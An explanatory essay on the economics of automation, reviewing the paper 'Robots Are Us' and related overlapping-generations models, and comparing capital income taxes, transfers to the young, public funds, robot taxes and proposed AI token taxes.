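# Sharing automation's gains across generations: the fiscal proposals in "Robots Are Us"

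## The loss the paper predicts and the remedies it proposes

*Robots Are Us* (2015) is a working paper on the economics of automation by Seth Benzell, Laurence Kotlikoff, Guillermo LaGarda and Jeffrey Sachs. The economists ask whether smart machines will replace workers as the internal combustion engine replaced horses, and what happens next in an economy where those workers also buy the products and pay for the investment. They conclude that smart machines can enrich people alive when the machines arrive and impoverish people born later, but that a government can prevent the later loss by taxing the winners and keeping up saving and investment.

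The National Bureau of Economic Research, an American research organisation, issued *Robots Are Us* in February 2015 and a revision in October 2018. Benzell, Kotlikoff and colleagues (2017) published a version through the Inter-American Development Bank, LaGarda's employer. The Boston University version, by Benzell, Kotlikoff and colleagues (2019), is dated January 2019. In *Are We Missing the Real Danger from AI?*, an essay from about a decade after the first version, Kotlikoff says that one journal after another has rejected the paper as "too conjectural". The 2017 and 2018 versions share a basic model but differ in their remedies and some of their results.

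### How longer-lasting code can shrink an economy

"Robots Are Us" uses an overlapping-generations model, in which each generation works and saves when young and lives on its savings when old. Each period therefore has one young and one old generation, and lasts roughly 30 to 40 years. People consume two things, which the 2018 revision calls corn and prayers. Corn stands for whatever machines can make. Making it takes capital, which is the equipment and buildings that the young buy with their savings, and code, the paper's term for software, rules and trained systems. Prayers stand for personal services, which only human labour can produce. High-tech workers can either write code or work in services, while low-tech workers can only work in services.

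Smart machines arrive in this economy as a rise in the code retention rate, written δ, which is the share of existing code still useful in the next period. The stock of code follows a simple rule:

code now = δ × code last period + code written now

The predicted loss starts with old code doing the same job as well as new code, which means today's coders compete with the work of coders who have retired or died. "Robots Are Us" gives the example of Junior, the world computer chess champion of 2013. Junior can beat any living person, so nobody needs to hire programmers to write another program that beats people at chess.

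When δ rises, coders earn more at first because they can sell the future use of a program as well as its present use, which raises the price of new code. Workers leave services for coding, so services become scarcer and more expensive, and in most versions of the model pay rises there too. But as code accumulates, each new piece adds less to output, until the only coding left to do is replacing what wears out. The surplus coders return to services and push down pay there. Since the young save out of their wages, lower wages reduce saving and therefore capital. Code is worth less with less capital to run on, so wages fall again.

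Capital also suffers in a more direct way. Code that lasts is an asset, somebody has to own it, and the savings that buy it cannot also buy equipment:

capital next period = s × income of the young − value of the old code they buy

Here s is the saving share, the fraction of income that the young save (φ in the paper). If capital falls far enough, the economy ends up producing less than before, despite better technology. Economists call it immiserating growth when an improvement in technology leaves later generations worse off than they would have been without it.

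### The main simulation

In the main run of the 2018 revision, δ jumps permanently from 0 to 0.7 and the young save a fifth of their income (s = 0.2). High-tech and low-tech workers are interchangeable in services, so everyone earns the same wage. Benzell and colleagues report the welfare effect of a change as the percentage change in lifetime consumption that would be equally good or bad.

| | Early effect | Long run |
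|---|---|---|
| National income | +7.8% at its peak | −4.2% |
| Real wages | +7.6% | −24.8% |
| Labour's share of income (75.0% before) | 75.7% | 57.5% |
| Lifetime welfare | +14.2% for the first young generation | −16.5% for later generations |

People who are already old when the change comes are about as well off as before. Those who are young then earn the boom wages and later retire on higher interest. Everyone born much later earns the low wages.

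Corn output in this run is proportional to the square root of capital times code. After six periods the economy has about 50 percent more code and 65 percent less capital, and √(1.5 × 0.35) is about 0.72, which matches the 28 percent fall in corn output that the paper reports. Wages measured in corn fall by 43.4 percent, as does the price of prayers. Half of all spending goes on prayers, so the buying power of wages falls by less, 24.8 percent. Lifetime welfare falls by less still, because the interest rate more than doubles and savers live partly on interest.

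In the main simulation, the capital stock starts falling immediately, with no investment boom, because the extra saving goes into claims on old code. Kotlikoff's essay instead describes a long boom in which higher wages bring more saving and investment before the bust.

These numbers are illustrations, not estimates from data. Benzell and colleagues set most of the shares in the model at one half and the productivity terms at one. A δ of 0.7 means that a typical company replaces about 1 percent of its code each year, and they acknowledge that nobody knows the true rate. American tax rules set a useful life of 3 years for licensed software and let firms write off custom software over 15, which would imply a far lower δ. But some nuclear reactors still run programs more than 50 years old. The income results also depend on the choice of price index. With the same δ and s, the 2017 version reported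 that national income rose by 16 percent and then fell to 13 percent below its starting level. The 2018 revision uses a different index and has much smaller swings. The welfare figures hardly changed between versions (14 percent up and 17 percent down in 2017), so they are more robust than the income figures.

The loss is also only one outcome the model allows. A high enough saving share turns it into a gain, and so does easy substitution between capital and code. If one can fully replace the other, a growing stock of code does not reduce what a new coder adds, so it does not push wages down. In an appendix, firms can choose between code that replaces labour and code that replaces capital. Later generations can still lose in that case if the improvement favours the labour-replacing code.

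### Why the loss depends on bequests

People in this economy spend all they own before they die, so the young start with only their wages. If the first generation, which is 14.2 percent better off, cared about its grandchildren as much as about itself, it would foresee their low wages and pass on part of its windfall. The inheritance would make up for the saving that those wages could no longer support.

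Many economists model households as a family line that in effect lives forever. Immiserating growth cannot happen in such a model, as Benzell and colleagues point out, because a shortage of capital raises interest rates and the family immediately saves more. Kotlikoff names the best-known automation model of this type, which Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo published in 2018. Its households automatically share the gains across generations. The model also assumes that only humans invent new tasks, so demand for human work never runs out. Kotlikoff rejects that assumption too, arguing that AI already out-innovates people at a range of tasks and that few people invent anything.

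"Robots Are Us" calls the evidence against altruism "very strong" and cites four studies from the 1990s. Kotlikoff co-wrote all four, so the evidence cited is narrow, though not necessarily wrong. Even if families do not behave as one immortal household, parents may still leave something to their children, and any inheritance that the heirs kept invested would soften the loss. In his own essay, Kotlikoff allows for owners of code who are too rich to spend everything in a lifetime and who leave the rest to their heirs. The truth probably lies between a model with no bequests and one with an immortal household, in which case the main simulation overstates the damage by an amount that the paper gives no way to estimate.

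### The remedies as the authors word them

The government can pass the gains on to later generations if parents will not. In its conclusion, the 2017 version of "Robots Are Us" proposes taxing the workers who benefit from the breakthrough and saving the proceeds. Benzell and colleagues expect this to stop the capital stock from falling and to "provide a fund to pay workers a basic stipend as their wages decline". This amounts to a public investment fund, which is a set of assets that a government buys with tax revenue and holds to pay out the returns later. The stipend resembles a universal basic income, a regular cash payment to everyone regardless of their means or whether they work, except that it goes to workers and comes out of savings.

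The 2018 revision drops the stipend. Benzell and colleagues instead propose taxing "high-skilled workers who benefit" and investing the proceeds, which they say "keeps the capital stock and wages from falling". The 2017 fund compensates people for a decline in wages, whereas the 2018 investment is supposed to prevent that decline, leaving no loss to compensate. The revision also sets a clearer standard, requiring the policy to benefit all current and future workers and people who are already old. That is close to a gain for every generation, a test that a policy passes if no generation, living or unborn, is worse off than it would be without the new technology and some are better off.

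Both versions tax people's incomes, and neither proposes an automation tax, meaning a tax on buying or using machines or AI that replace labour. The 2018 wording, which targets only the high-skilled, fits the main simulation poorly. Low-tech workers there earn the same wage as high-tech workers and gain just as much from the boom, so the tax would miss half of the winners. It fits the paper's other simulations better, because in those the two kinds of worker complement each other and coders take most of the early gain.

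"Robots Are Us" proposes these remedies but does not simulate them. It gives no tax rate or fund size, and it does not show how welfare would change over time under the policy. The authors write only that tax and transfer policies "could be added to our model", and refer to a companion paper, *Robots* (Sachs, Benzell and LaGarda, 2015), which uses a simpler framework and concludes that redistribution across generations can let all generations gain. Kotlikoff's essay raises a practical difficulty that neither version mentions in its conclusion. He expects the old to move their wealth abroad if a government threatens to take and preserve it, especially when a few people own most of the code. The model cannot capture this response because it has no foreign countries.

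### Policies the authors warn against

"Robots Are Us" also warns against limiting how much people work. Fewer workers or shorter hours may raise the hourly wage for a while, but they reduce total labour income. In the paper's model, saving comes out of that income, so saving falls too, which leads to less capital and, in time, lower wages.

"Robots Are Us" extends the warning to minimum wages with less support, since none of its simulations includes one. Its argument starts from the observation that making living coders more productive benefits everyone. In one sensitivity run (δ rising to 0.5, s = 0.5), a 50 percent increase in coding productivity turns a 1.0 percent long-run loss for high-tech workers into a 21.0 percent gain. The paper then argues that restricting labour is equivalent to making it less productive, so a higher minimum wage, which restricts labour, must backfire. This follows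 if a minimum wage only reduces employment. The model has no employers with the power to hold wages down and gives leisure no value, and those are the usual grounds for thinking that a minimum wage or a shorter week might help.

The 2018 revision examines compulsory open-source code more fully, using a different set-up. δ rises only to 0.25, the young save half their income, and new firms can enter by paying a fixed cost, so the results are not comparable with those of the main run. When code becomes free to every firm one period after somebody writes it, coders can no longer sell its future use, and the rise in δ gives them no reason to write more. The free code attracts new firms, whose number more than doubles, but they need coders less because so much code is free. In the long run, high-tech workers are 9.7 percent worse off and low-tech workers 8.0 percent better off.

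"Robots Are Us" compares this with code that is just as easy to copy but that coders can license to every firm. Households then gain 11.5 percent in the long run, but people who are old when the change comes lose 2.6 percent. The long-run gain depends on free entry. As long as a new firm can pay its fixed cost and receive a fixed amount of public code, the value of additional code cannot fall below a certain level, which protects coders' pay. The paper notes that with a fixed number of firms, as in an oligopoly, coders lose this protection and immiserating growth becomes possible again.

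The case against open code therefore depends on who gains and when. In 2017 Benzell and colleagues reported that open code would lower long-run national income by 8 percent. In 2018 they reported that it would benefit low-tech workers, raise welfare in the short run and make market power less concentrated, though they added that other parameter values would leave both low-tech and high-tech workers worse off.

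### Signs that the loss is happening

The model implies that labour's share of income should fall, capital per worker should shrink and interest rates should rise. The evidence is strongest for the first prediction. By the three measures Benzell and colleagues use, labour's share of American income fell by 4.9 to 6.0 percentage points from 1975 to 2014.

Labor's share of income has fallen further since. The Bureau of Labor Statistics (2026) first put it at 53.8 percent for the last quarter of 2025, a record low at the time. The bureau's *Productivity and Costs* (2026) put it at 52.8 percent for the second quarter of 2026, the lowest since the series began in 1947. Because the data were later revised, the gap between the two figures is not an exact measure of the fall. *US labor share of national income falls to record low* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports the Federal Reserve official Barr as saying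 that the share stayed between 60 and 65 percent after the Second World War and began to fall in 2001. A separate Commerce Department measure, which divides workers' pay and benefits by gross domestic income, stood at 49.6 percent in the third quarter of 2026. The Main Street Independent (2026), in *Workers' share of US income falls to 49.6% in third quarter*, reports that if the pattern holds, workers will receive less than half of American income in 2026 as a whole, which has not happened in any other year since 1929.

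However, a falling labour share is weak evidence of the loss. Other economists attribute the earlier decline to the accumulation of ordinary capital or to rising property values rather than to smart machines. More importantly, labour's share falls in the long run in all of the authors' 2018 simulations, including those in which later generations end up better off, so the model predicts a record low whether those generations gain or lose.

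Capital per worker is closer to the cause, since the loss occurs in the model only if capital runs short. American capital per worker grew by an average of 2.5 percent a year from 1985, but from 2011 it fell by about 0.5 percent a year. In 2017 the authors called this the longest and most dramatic decrease on record. A year later they wrote more cautiously that it remained to be seen whether the short-term trend would continue. They also argue that the official series understates the fall because it counts intellectual property as capital, which would be code in their model.

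Scarce capital should earn a high return, and in the paper's main simulation the interest rate ends up 110 percent higher than it began. But by 2018, when the authors revised the paper, actual real interest rates had been falling steadily since the mid-1980s. They acknowledge the problem and cite separate work by Benzell and Erik Brynjolfsson, who suggest that digital abundance has made some other input scarce, one that capital, code and ordinary labour cannot replace. The authors say that adding such an input to the model would produce falling interest rates and leave the other results intact, but they have not added it. Without it, three decades of falling rates count against the idea that software was already making capital scarce.

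## Taxing the winners, paying the young and keeping up saving

Two related papers by some of the same economists quantify the kind of policy that "Robots Are Us" only names. Both use overlapping-generations models in which better machines lower the pay of the young, who then save less. They differ from "Robots Are Us" on who gains first, and therefore on whom a government should tax.

### A levy on machines that already exist

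Sachs and Kotlikoff (2012), in *Smart Machines and Long-Term Misery*, treat all young workers as unskilled. The young invest their savings in machines and in their own training, so the old own the machines and have the skills. Better machines make skilled work more valuable but can replace the young. An elasticity of substitution measures how easily one input can replace another. The pay of the young falls if the elasticity between machines and unskilled labour is greater than the elasticity between their joint product and skilled labour, divided by the skilled share of income.

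In the paper's illustration, machines can fully replace unskilled workers, the young save half their income, and machines suddenly become ten times as productive. The wage of the young drops at once from 5.10 to 2.53 and then settles at 2.03. The government responds with a surprise levy on the old, taking 0.25 of the 1.13 units of machinery they own. It keeps these machines as, in effect, a public investment fund, using their earnings to replace them as they wear out and paying the rest to whoever is young at the time.

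| Generation | Lifetime utility without policy | With the levy and payments |
|---|---|---|
| Lived before the improvement | 5.76 | 5.76 |
| Old when machines improve | 11.22 | 10.48 |
| Young when machines improve | 5.70 | 19.32 |
| Born one period later | 4.58 | 16.25 |
| Born after that | 4.58 | 16.40 |

These utility figures can be compared in percentages because they match an average of consumption in youth and old age. Later generations lose about 20 percent without the policy. If it is adopted, the generation that pays the levy gives up a small part of its windfall, and every later generation gains more than the one that paid.

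Under the policy, the wage still settles at its lower level of 2.03, but the young receive a payment of about 5 on top of it. Because they save half of whatever they receive, the economy also ends up with far more machines and skills.

The illustration makes the policy look easier than it would be. In the period of the improvement, a machine earns about 25 times its cost, up from 5 times before. Even if the government took every machine, the old would be better off than without the improvement, because their skills alone would earn more than their skills and machines together did before. The paper also contains two slips. It describes the levy as about 18 percent of the machinery, but that is the levy divided by the stock of skills, and the correct share is 22 percent. The text also gives an exponent of 0.5 in the production function, but the results in the table require 0.6.

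### A grant equal to the fall in the wage

The 2015 companion paper "Robots" replaces the one-off levy with a permanent tax. Sachs and colleagues distinguish ordinary machines, which need workers, from robots, which produce without them. Each unit of saving invested in robots produces Θ units of output one period later, so nobody will invest in ordinary machines that return less than Θ. When Θ rises, savers therefore move money from machines into robots. Workers are left with fewer machines each, and their wage falls:

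w = (1 − ε)(ε/Θ)^(ε/(1−ε))

Here ε is capital's share of income in ordinary production. The formula does not contain the total amount of capital. Sachs, Benzell and Lagarda (2018), in *A One-Sector Model of Robotic Immiserization*, a later version of the simpler half of the paper, explain that robots fix the return on saving, and the return fixes the number of machines per worker. Any extra saving goes into robots and leaves the wage unchanged. (The 2018 version prints the exponent as 1/(1−ε), which does not follow from its own equations.)

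A rise in Θ also helps people, because they earn more on their savings. In the long run the lower wage outweighs the higher return if

ε/(1−ε) > s

where s is the saving share. If capital's share is a third, the left side is one half, so later generations lose unless the young save at least half their income.

Sachs and colleagues propose that the government pay each young generation a grant equal to the fall in their wage caused by better robots. The grant returns their income to its old level and keeps up their saving. The government funds it by taxing retirees' capital income, meaning what they earn on their savings beyond the amount they put in.

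These numbers are illustrative and do not come from the paper. Suppose ε = 1/3, s = 0.3, and Θ rises from 2 to 3. The wage falls from 0.272 to 0.222, so the young receive a grant of 0.050. They again have 0.272 and save 0.082 of it. When they retire, their savings have tripled to 0.245, of which 0.163 is taxable income. A tax of about 31 percent on that income pays for the next grant of 0.050.

| | Income when young | Received per unit saved | Lifetime welfare change |
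|---|---|---|---|
| Before the improvement | 0.272 | 2.00 | |
| No policy: generation that retires as robots improve | 0.272 | 3.00 | +12.9% |
| No policy: all later generations | 0.222 | 3.00 | −7.8% |
| Grant and tax: every generation from the one that retires as robots improve | 0.272 | 2.39 | +5.5% |

The tax can pay for the grant because retirees gain more than workers lose. When the robots improve, retirees receive 0.082 more than before and workers earn 0.050 less. The difference of 0.032 is new output, and retirees keep it after paying the tax. Total output rises by 7 percent when the robots improve, with or without the policy. It stays there if the young receive the grant, but otherwise their saving falls and output ends up 3 percent below where it started.

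### The paper's own simulation

Sachs and colleagues simulate a rise in robot productivity from 1.25 to 2 in a richer model, which adds a second good that robots cannot make. Without a policy, welfare rises briefly and then falls well below its original level. With a tax of about 70 percent on capital income, every generation gains.

However, the simulation starts from a value of Θ that the model rules out. People build robots only if they save more than ordinary machines can absorb at the return that robots offer. In the one-good model, this requires Θ to be greater than ε/(s(1−ε)). The illustration above meets this condition, since Θ starts at 2 and the threshold is 1.67. With the paper's parameters (ε = 0.33, s = 0.3), the threshold is about 1.64, so nobody would build robots at the simulation's starting value of 1.25. Adding the second good does not change this, because the simulation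 gives both goods the same capital share.

The paper's starting capital confirms the problem. It is 0.104, but at Θ = 1.25 ordinary machines alone would absorb 0.137, so the economy would need a negative number of robots. *Essays on two contemporary topics through an intergenerational lens* (Lagarda Cuevas, 2017), the third author's doctoral thesis, corrects the formula for when robots come into use but keeps the same starting capital.

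Recalculating the simulation from a start without robots, with the other parameters unchanged, lowers the tax needed from about 69 percent to 31 percent, which matches the earlier illustration only by coincidence. The long-run loss without a policy falls from 8.7 to 3.7 percent, and the gain with the policy falls from 1.4 to 0.9 percent. Every generation still gains, but a gain below one percent leaves little room for administrative costs or mistakes.

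A second simulation starts without robots, and their productivity then rises every five periods. The first improvements reduce welfare. Later the economy swings between periods in which robots make all of the automatable good and periods in which workers return to making it. The last improvement starts unlimited growth, because robots are so productive that the price of what only people can make keeps rising, and wages and saving rise with it. With the printed parameters, this requires Θ to exceed about 7.6. The loss in welfare may therefore be temporary, but several generations could live through it before this growth begins. Suitable transfers make every generation better off than under a ban on robots, and they also prevent the swings.

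### Taxing the early winners and investing the proceeds

Taxing the workers who gain from the boom and investing the money could work in the model of "Robots Are Us" because more capital makes code more valuable, which raises the pay of the people who write it. In the 2015 model, the same investment would only add robots, and the wage would stay low. A fund would then have to pay its earnings to the young, as the 2017 version of "Robots Are Us" suggested. The choice between investing to support wages and investing to fund payments that replace them depends on whether extra capital still makes workers more productive.

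In the 2018 revision, Benzell and colleagues show how much saving matters by simulating a rise in the code retention rate δ from 0 to 0.5 in economies that differ only in their saving share.

| Saving share (s) | Capital in the long run (100 before) | Long-run welfare, high-tech workers | Long-run welfare, low-tech workers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 47 | −22.4% | +0.8% |
| 0.5 | 72 | −1.0% | +18.8% |
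| 0.9 | 92 | +10.5% | +26.5% |

These runs compare economies whose people have different saving habits, each measured against its own past. They do not test a policy that raises saving. People in the high-saving economy save 90 percent of their income because they care mostly about consumption in old age. A government that made people in the low-saving economy save that much would take away consumption they value, and the table does not include that loss.

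High saving alone also does not produce a gain for every generation. When the saving share is 0.9, people who are already old when code improves lose 4.7 percent, because the services they buy become more expensive. Low-tech workers who are young at that time lose 1.9 percent. The old lose 2.5 percent when the share is 0.5 and 0.1 percent when it is 0.1, and young low-tech workers gain in both cases.

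In the paper's main simulation, the first young generation gains 14.2 percent from the new technology. By a rough calculation, a tax could take about 12 percent of this generation's income before leaving it worse off than without the technology. If the government invested all the revenue, total saving out of the generation's income would rise from 20 to about 30 percent. The true limit on the tax is lower, because extra capital reduces the interest these people earn in retirement.

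The government would also have to collect the money early, because the wage boom is short. Korinek and Lockwood (2025) write in *Public Finance in the Age of AI* that machines capable of nearly all valuable work may gradually erode labour income as a tax base. A tax on retirees' capital income avoids this problem because capital's share of income grows as labour's share shrinks.

### Saving that responds to the tax

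In the 2015 model, the young save the same share of their income whatever the tax on capital income, which removes the usual worry that such a tax will make people save less. This result follows from the assumption that people have logarithmic preferences. A lower return makes saving less attractive but also means people need to save more for retirement, and under these preferences the two effects cancel exactly.

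The scheme does not depend heavily on this assumption. In the illustration with Θ rising from 2 to 3, savers receive 2.39 per unit after tax, compared with 2 before the robots improved. People who save more when the return is higher would save more than they used to, although less than they would without the tax. If they saved less for some other reason, the government would need a higher tax rate to pay for the same grant. Saving would have to fall by about 39 percent before the higher tax took away the whole gain in savers' return.

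The 2012 levy is more fragile because it has to come as a surprise. It takes machines that people have already built, so they cannot respond by building fewer. After one levy, savers may expect another. Since the levy falls on machines and not on skills, they would then put more of their savings into training. That might be good for them, but it would leave the next government with fewer machines to take.

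### Capital that moves abroad

Kotlikoff's worry that the old would move their wealth abroad applies to both designs, but neither model includes foreign countries. In the same illustration, an investor who could earn 3 abroad without paying the tax would not accept 2.39 at home. Investors would probably move robots first, since robots need no local workers. This would not lower the wage, but it would remove more than half of the taxed capital. Funding the same grant would then require a tax rate of about 67 percent on the remaining machines, which would give their owners a strong reason to move them abroad too. Wages would fall further once they did.

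A government can avoid much of this by taxing its residents' worldwide income, as long as it can find out about their foreign income and they do not emigrate. A tax on capital located in the country does not have this advantage.

Another chapter of Lagarda Cuevas's thesis gives some idea of who would suffer. It simulates sanctions that cut Russia off from the world economy, using a model with six regions and about ninety generations in each. When sanctions greatly reduce Russia's capital, the young tend to suffer more than the old, who recover part of their losses through higher interest rates. Sanctions are very different from a tax, but the result suggests that a policy that drove capital away would hurt the young people it was meant to help.

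### Winners who are hard to identify in time

All these models can produce a long-run loss, but they differ in who gains first. In the 2012 and 2015 models, people near retirement who already own capital gain first, while the young lose immediately. In the main simulation of "Robots Are Us", the young gain first and the old gain almost nothing. Taxing retirees in that simulation would leave them worse off than without the technology, while taxing young workers in the 2015 model would burden the first people to lose. A government would therefore need to know which model fits before choosing whom to tax.

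The government also needs different information for each route. It can wait until wages fall before paying grants, but if it plans to invest the winners' money, it has to tax them while wages are still rising and the harm is only a forecast.

Measuring the fall in wages is difficult too. In the 2015 model, the wage would have stayed constant without better robots, so the government can subtract the new wage from the old one. In a real economy, nobody can observe what wages would have been without better robots, and wages also fall for other reasons. Sachs and Kotlikoff say that competition from workers in China, India and other emerging economies explains part of the decline in unskilled pay in America. If the government attributed the whole decline to robots, the grant could be larger than the gain from robots, and the tax would then leave retirees worse off.

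### Later governments that stop paying or spend the fund

The 2015 scheme has to continue for as long as robots keep wages low. Each generation receives the grant when young and pays the tax when old, so a generation does best if the government abolishes the scheme just as that generation retires. In the illustration, the retiring generation would gain 12.9 percent instead of 5.5 percent, and everyone younger would lose 7.8 percent. Retirees can vote for abolition, but most of the people who would lose from it are not yet born.

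A fund removes the need to tax each new generation of retirees, but a later government can spend it. In the 2012 illustration, selling the fund's machines and giving the money to the young would raise that generation's income by only about 3 percent, and all later generations would fall from 16.40 back to 4.58. The gap is so large because a machine in this example earns about twenty times its cost in a single period. With more realistic returns, a fund would have to be much larger to make the same payments, which would make spending it more tempting. Neither paper models a government that can reverse its earlier decisions.

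## Automation taxes judged by what each generation gains

The schemes described so far tax people on what they earn or own and leave firms free to produce as cheaply as they can. An automation tax makes replacing workers more expensive, so it changes how firms produce. This can protect wages, but the economy loses some of the output the new technology would have added.

### A robot tax and a capital income tax in the same economy

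In the illustration from the 2015 companion model (ε = 1/3, s = 0.3), savers own 0.0817 of capital per worker when robot productivity Θ rises from 2 to 3. Without a policy, they keep only 0.037 of it in ordinary machines and put the rest into robots, and the wage falls from 0.272 to 0.222. If the government takes a third of what robots produce, robots return 2 after tax, as they did before they improved. Savers then keep 0.068 in ordinary machines, and the wage stays at 0.272.

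The drawback of the robot tax is that it keeps some savings in machines that return little more than 2 when they could have gone into robots that produce 3. Output rises by 0.014 instead of 0.032, less than half as much.

A like-for-like comparison uses a tax that also leaves savers with 2 per unit but applies to all their capital income, whether from robots or ordinary machines. Of the 3 that savers get back per unit, 1 is their original saving and 2 is income. The tax therefore has to take half of that income, compared with 31 percent in the transfer scheme described earlier. In both cases the government pays all the revenue to the young.

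| | No policy | Robot tax | Tax on all capital income |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wage after robots improve | 0.222 | 0.272 | 0.222 |
| Extra output in that period | 0.032 | 0.014 | 0.032 |
| First payment to the young | none | 0.014 | 0.082 |
| Welfare of those who retire as robots improve | +12.9% | 0 | 0 |
| Welfare of those who are young at that time | −7.8% | +5.0% | +11.6% |
| Welfare of later generations in the long run | −7.8% | +7.1% | +16.6% |

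Neither tax leaves any generation worse off than it would be without better robots, but the capital income tax gives later generations more than twice as much as the robot tax does. The gains from the robot tax also depend heavily on how the government spends the revenue. Under that tax, workers and savers receive exactly what they did before robots improved, so the revenue is the entire gain. If the government spent it on something of no use to the young, they would be no better off than if robots had never improved.

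Gasteiger and Prettner (2020), in *Automation, Stagnation, and the Implications of a Robot Tax*, reach a similar result in a full overlapping-generations model. In their model, automation removes the usual limit on growth because adding capital no longer lowers its return. Growth still does not last, because automation holds down wages, which are the only source of investment. Their robot tax can raise output per person and welfare in the long run, but it cannot start lasting growth.

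The illustration shows how a tax on machines can increase output. Without a policy, lower wages reduce capital per worker from 0.082 to 0.067. With the robot tax and the payments, capital per worker rises to 0.087, and output is about a tenth higher than without them. This supports the diagnosis in "Robots Are Us" that low saving by the young causes the loss. But a long-run result like Gasteiger and Prettner's does not show whether the tax makes people who are already old when it begins worse off.

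### Protecting workers who can no longer retrain

Other economists justify robot taxes by the harm automation does to workers alive today. They start from a theorem that Peter Diamond and James Mirrlees published in 1971. Under this theorem, a government that can tax every good and every kind of labour at a separate rate should not tax the things firms use in production. It does better to let output grow as much as possible and redistribute afterwards.

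In *Should Robots Be Taxed?* (2017), Rebelo, Teles and Guerreiro study a government that lacks those tools. In their model, robots replace routine workers and make non-routine workers more productive. The government can see what people earn but not whether their work is routine. If it pays generous support to people on low incomes, non-routine workers can cut their hours and claim it too. A robot tax narrows the wage gap between the two groups, which makes this less tempting and lets the government give routine workers more.

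People in the model choose an occupation before they start work and cannot change it later. In the 2020 revision, the best robot tax is 5.1 percent in the decade from 2018, 2.2 percent in the decade from 2028 and 0.6 percent in the decade from 2038. It falls to zero once the routine workers who chose their occupation before the policy began have retired. The economists estimate that the American tax system already taxed robots at an effective rate of 1.8 percent after the 2017 reform.

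This timetable is hard to reconcile with "Robots Are Us", in which the people who most need help are born later. Unlike "Robots Are Us", Rebelo and colleagues' model lets the young respond by learning non-routine skills. It also assumes that firms use up robots within a decade, so a shortage of saving plays no part. The government in their model must promise not to tax robots to help future routine workers, because the promise gives the young a reason to choose other work, but every later government would be better off breaking that promise.

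Rebelo and colleagues also summarise related work. Arnaud Costinot and Iván Werning estimate the best tax from a few measurable quantities, find that it is positive but small, and set out conditions under which it falls as automation advances. Ctirad Slavík and Hakki Yazici, by contrast, find that the best tax on equipment starts high and keeps rising, in a model where technology does not improve and workers cannot choose their skills. *Workers' Incentives and the Optimal Taxation of AI* (2026) extends that model to AI and concludes that a tax becomes worthwhile once cognitive workers consider switching to manual jobs. If AI closes off the occupations that the young would otherwise train for, the case for letting the tax fall to zero is much weaker.

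### Firms that automate away their own customers

Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas (2026) argue in *The AI Layoff Trap* for a tax on each automated task, without relying on concern for workers. A firm that replaces a worker keeps the whole cost saving, but the worker then spends less, and every firm in the market shares the lost sales.

In their model, N identical firms can replace a worker who costs w with AI that costs c. Each replacement reduces spending in the sector by

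d = λ(1 − η)w

where λ is the share of income that workers spend in the sector and η is the share of lost wages that new jobs or transfers replace. A firm loses only d/N in sales from its own decision. If k measures how quickly tasks become harder to automate, then

share of tasks each firm automates = (w − c − d/N)/k

share that would maximise the firms' total profit = (w − c − d)/k

In the paper's example, AI costs 30 percent of the wage, and workers spend half their income in the sector and recover 30 percent of lost wages. With very many firms, each automates twice as much as would be best for all of them. With seven firms and k equal to the wage, they automate 65 percent of tasks when 35 percent would be best. No firm gains by automating less, because its rivals' layoffs reduce its sales anyway.

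The remedy is a tax of d(1 − 1/N) per automated task, which charges each firm for the sales its rivals lose. In the seven-firm example, the tax is 30 percent of the wage. A profit tax doesn't affect how much firms automate, because it takes the same fraction of profit at any level of automation. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas suggest spending the revenue on wage insurance and retraining. If retraining works, displaced workers recover more of their income and the tax can fall.

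This conflicts with the 2015 companion model, where a tax on capital income works well and a tax on robots wastes output. The results differ because of what happens to the money that owners save. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas assume in their main model that owners spend none of their profit in the sector. In "Robots Are Us" and its companions, savings buy capital goods, so total spending always matches output. When Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas let owners spend part of their profit in the sector in an extension, the excess automation shrinks, and by their formula it would disappear if owners spent all of it there.

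The paper's measure of harm also leaves out the benefit of cheaper goods to buyers. Every task in the main model produces the same amount whoever does it, so lower spending reduces prices, not the quantity of goods, but the paper counts only money incomes. It acknowledges this omission when it considers more productive AI. The argument is therefore most convincing for a period of rapid layoffs in which owners hold on to their gains. According to the paper, the clearest sign would be falling profits alongside mass layoffs, and displacement has not yet been large or fast enough to test this. The model covers only one period, so it does not include later generations.

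### When machines do most of the work

Korinek and Lockwood consider an economy in which AI can do almost all valuable work. They would rely on consumption taxes as long as people remain the main consumers. They would tax AI tokens, the small units of data in which companies meter language model use, only when consumers buy them. Tokens that a firm uses to make something else would be exempt, for the reason Diamond and Mirrlees gave. Because taxes on robots or computing hardware discourage investment, Korinek and Lockwood would mostly keep these for a later stage, in which AI systems absorb resources for purposes that do not benefit people.

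In that later stage, they suggest an annual tax on the capital of such systems equal to the rate at which people discount the future, often put at around 4 percent. A higher tax would raise consumption now but leave less capital to grow. The proper rate therefore depends largely on how much later generations should count.

Korinek and Lockwood base their advice against taxing ordinary capital income on a model in which each person in effect lives forever, which rules out the loss described in "Robots Are Us". The consumption tax they prefer could still help in an overlapping-generations economy. They show that a constant consumption tax is equivalent to a tax on wages plus a one-off tax on existing wealth. Retirees in "Robots Are Us" spend everything they own, so they would pay much of it, and the government could pass the money to the young.

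They also describe an argument by Korinek and Joseph Stiglitz that does favour taxing robots. Such a tax gives inventors a reason to develop tools that make workers more productive instead of replacing them. The incentive stops working once labour has lost most of its value, which is another reason to tax early.

### Proposals before the US Congress

Ramzanali (2026), in *34 Ways to Tax AI*, sorts the options by who would pay. They include a robot tax, a layoff tax, equal taxation of labour and capital, and higher taxes on corporate income, capital gains and wealth. Higher capital taxes come closest to the transfer scheme, but a corporate income tax would miss some of the most prominent winners. Ramzanali notes that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI do not yet make a profit and so pay no federal corporate income tax. This helps explain why legislators have turned to taxes on sales, electricity and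 shares.

The most detailed plan for a token tax is the AI Tax and Work Protection Act, which Representative Greg Casar and two colleagues introduced in August 2026. Large AI companies would pay on the value of the tokens they sell or on their AI revenue, whichever gives the higher figure (Casar, *Casar Leads Introduction of New Bill To Protect Workers*, 2026). The tax would start at 2 percent of token value or 3 percent of revenue while unemployment is 5 percent or less, and the rates would rise with unemployment above that level (Osmonbekov, *A new bill would tax AI tokens to fund jobs*, 2026). The money would fund a Work Protection Administration that creates jobs in housing, infrastructure, child care and elder care. The House referred the bill to two committees (U.S. Congress record).

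The Casar bill does not exempt AI that firms use in production, so it works partly like a robot tax, though a weak one at first. In the illustration, a 3 percent tax on what robots produce would reverse only about 7 percent of the fall in the wage.

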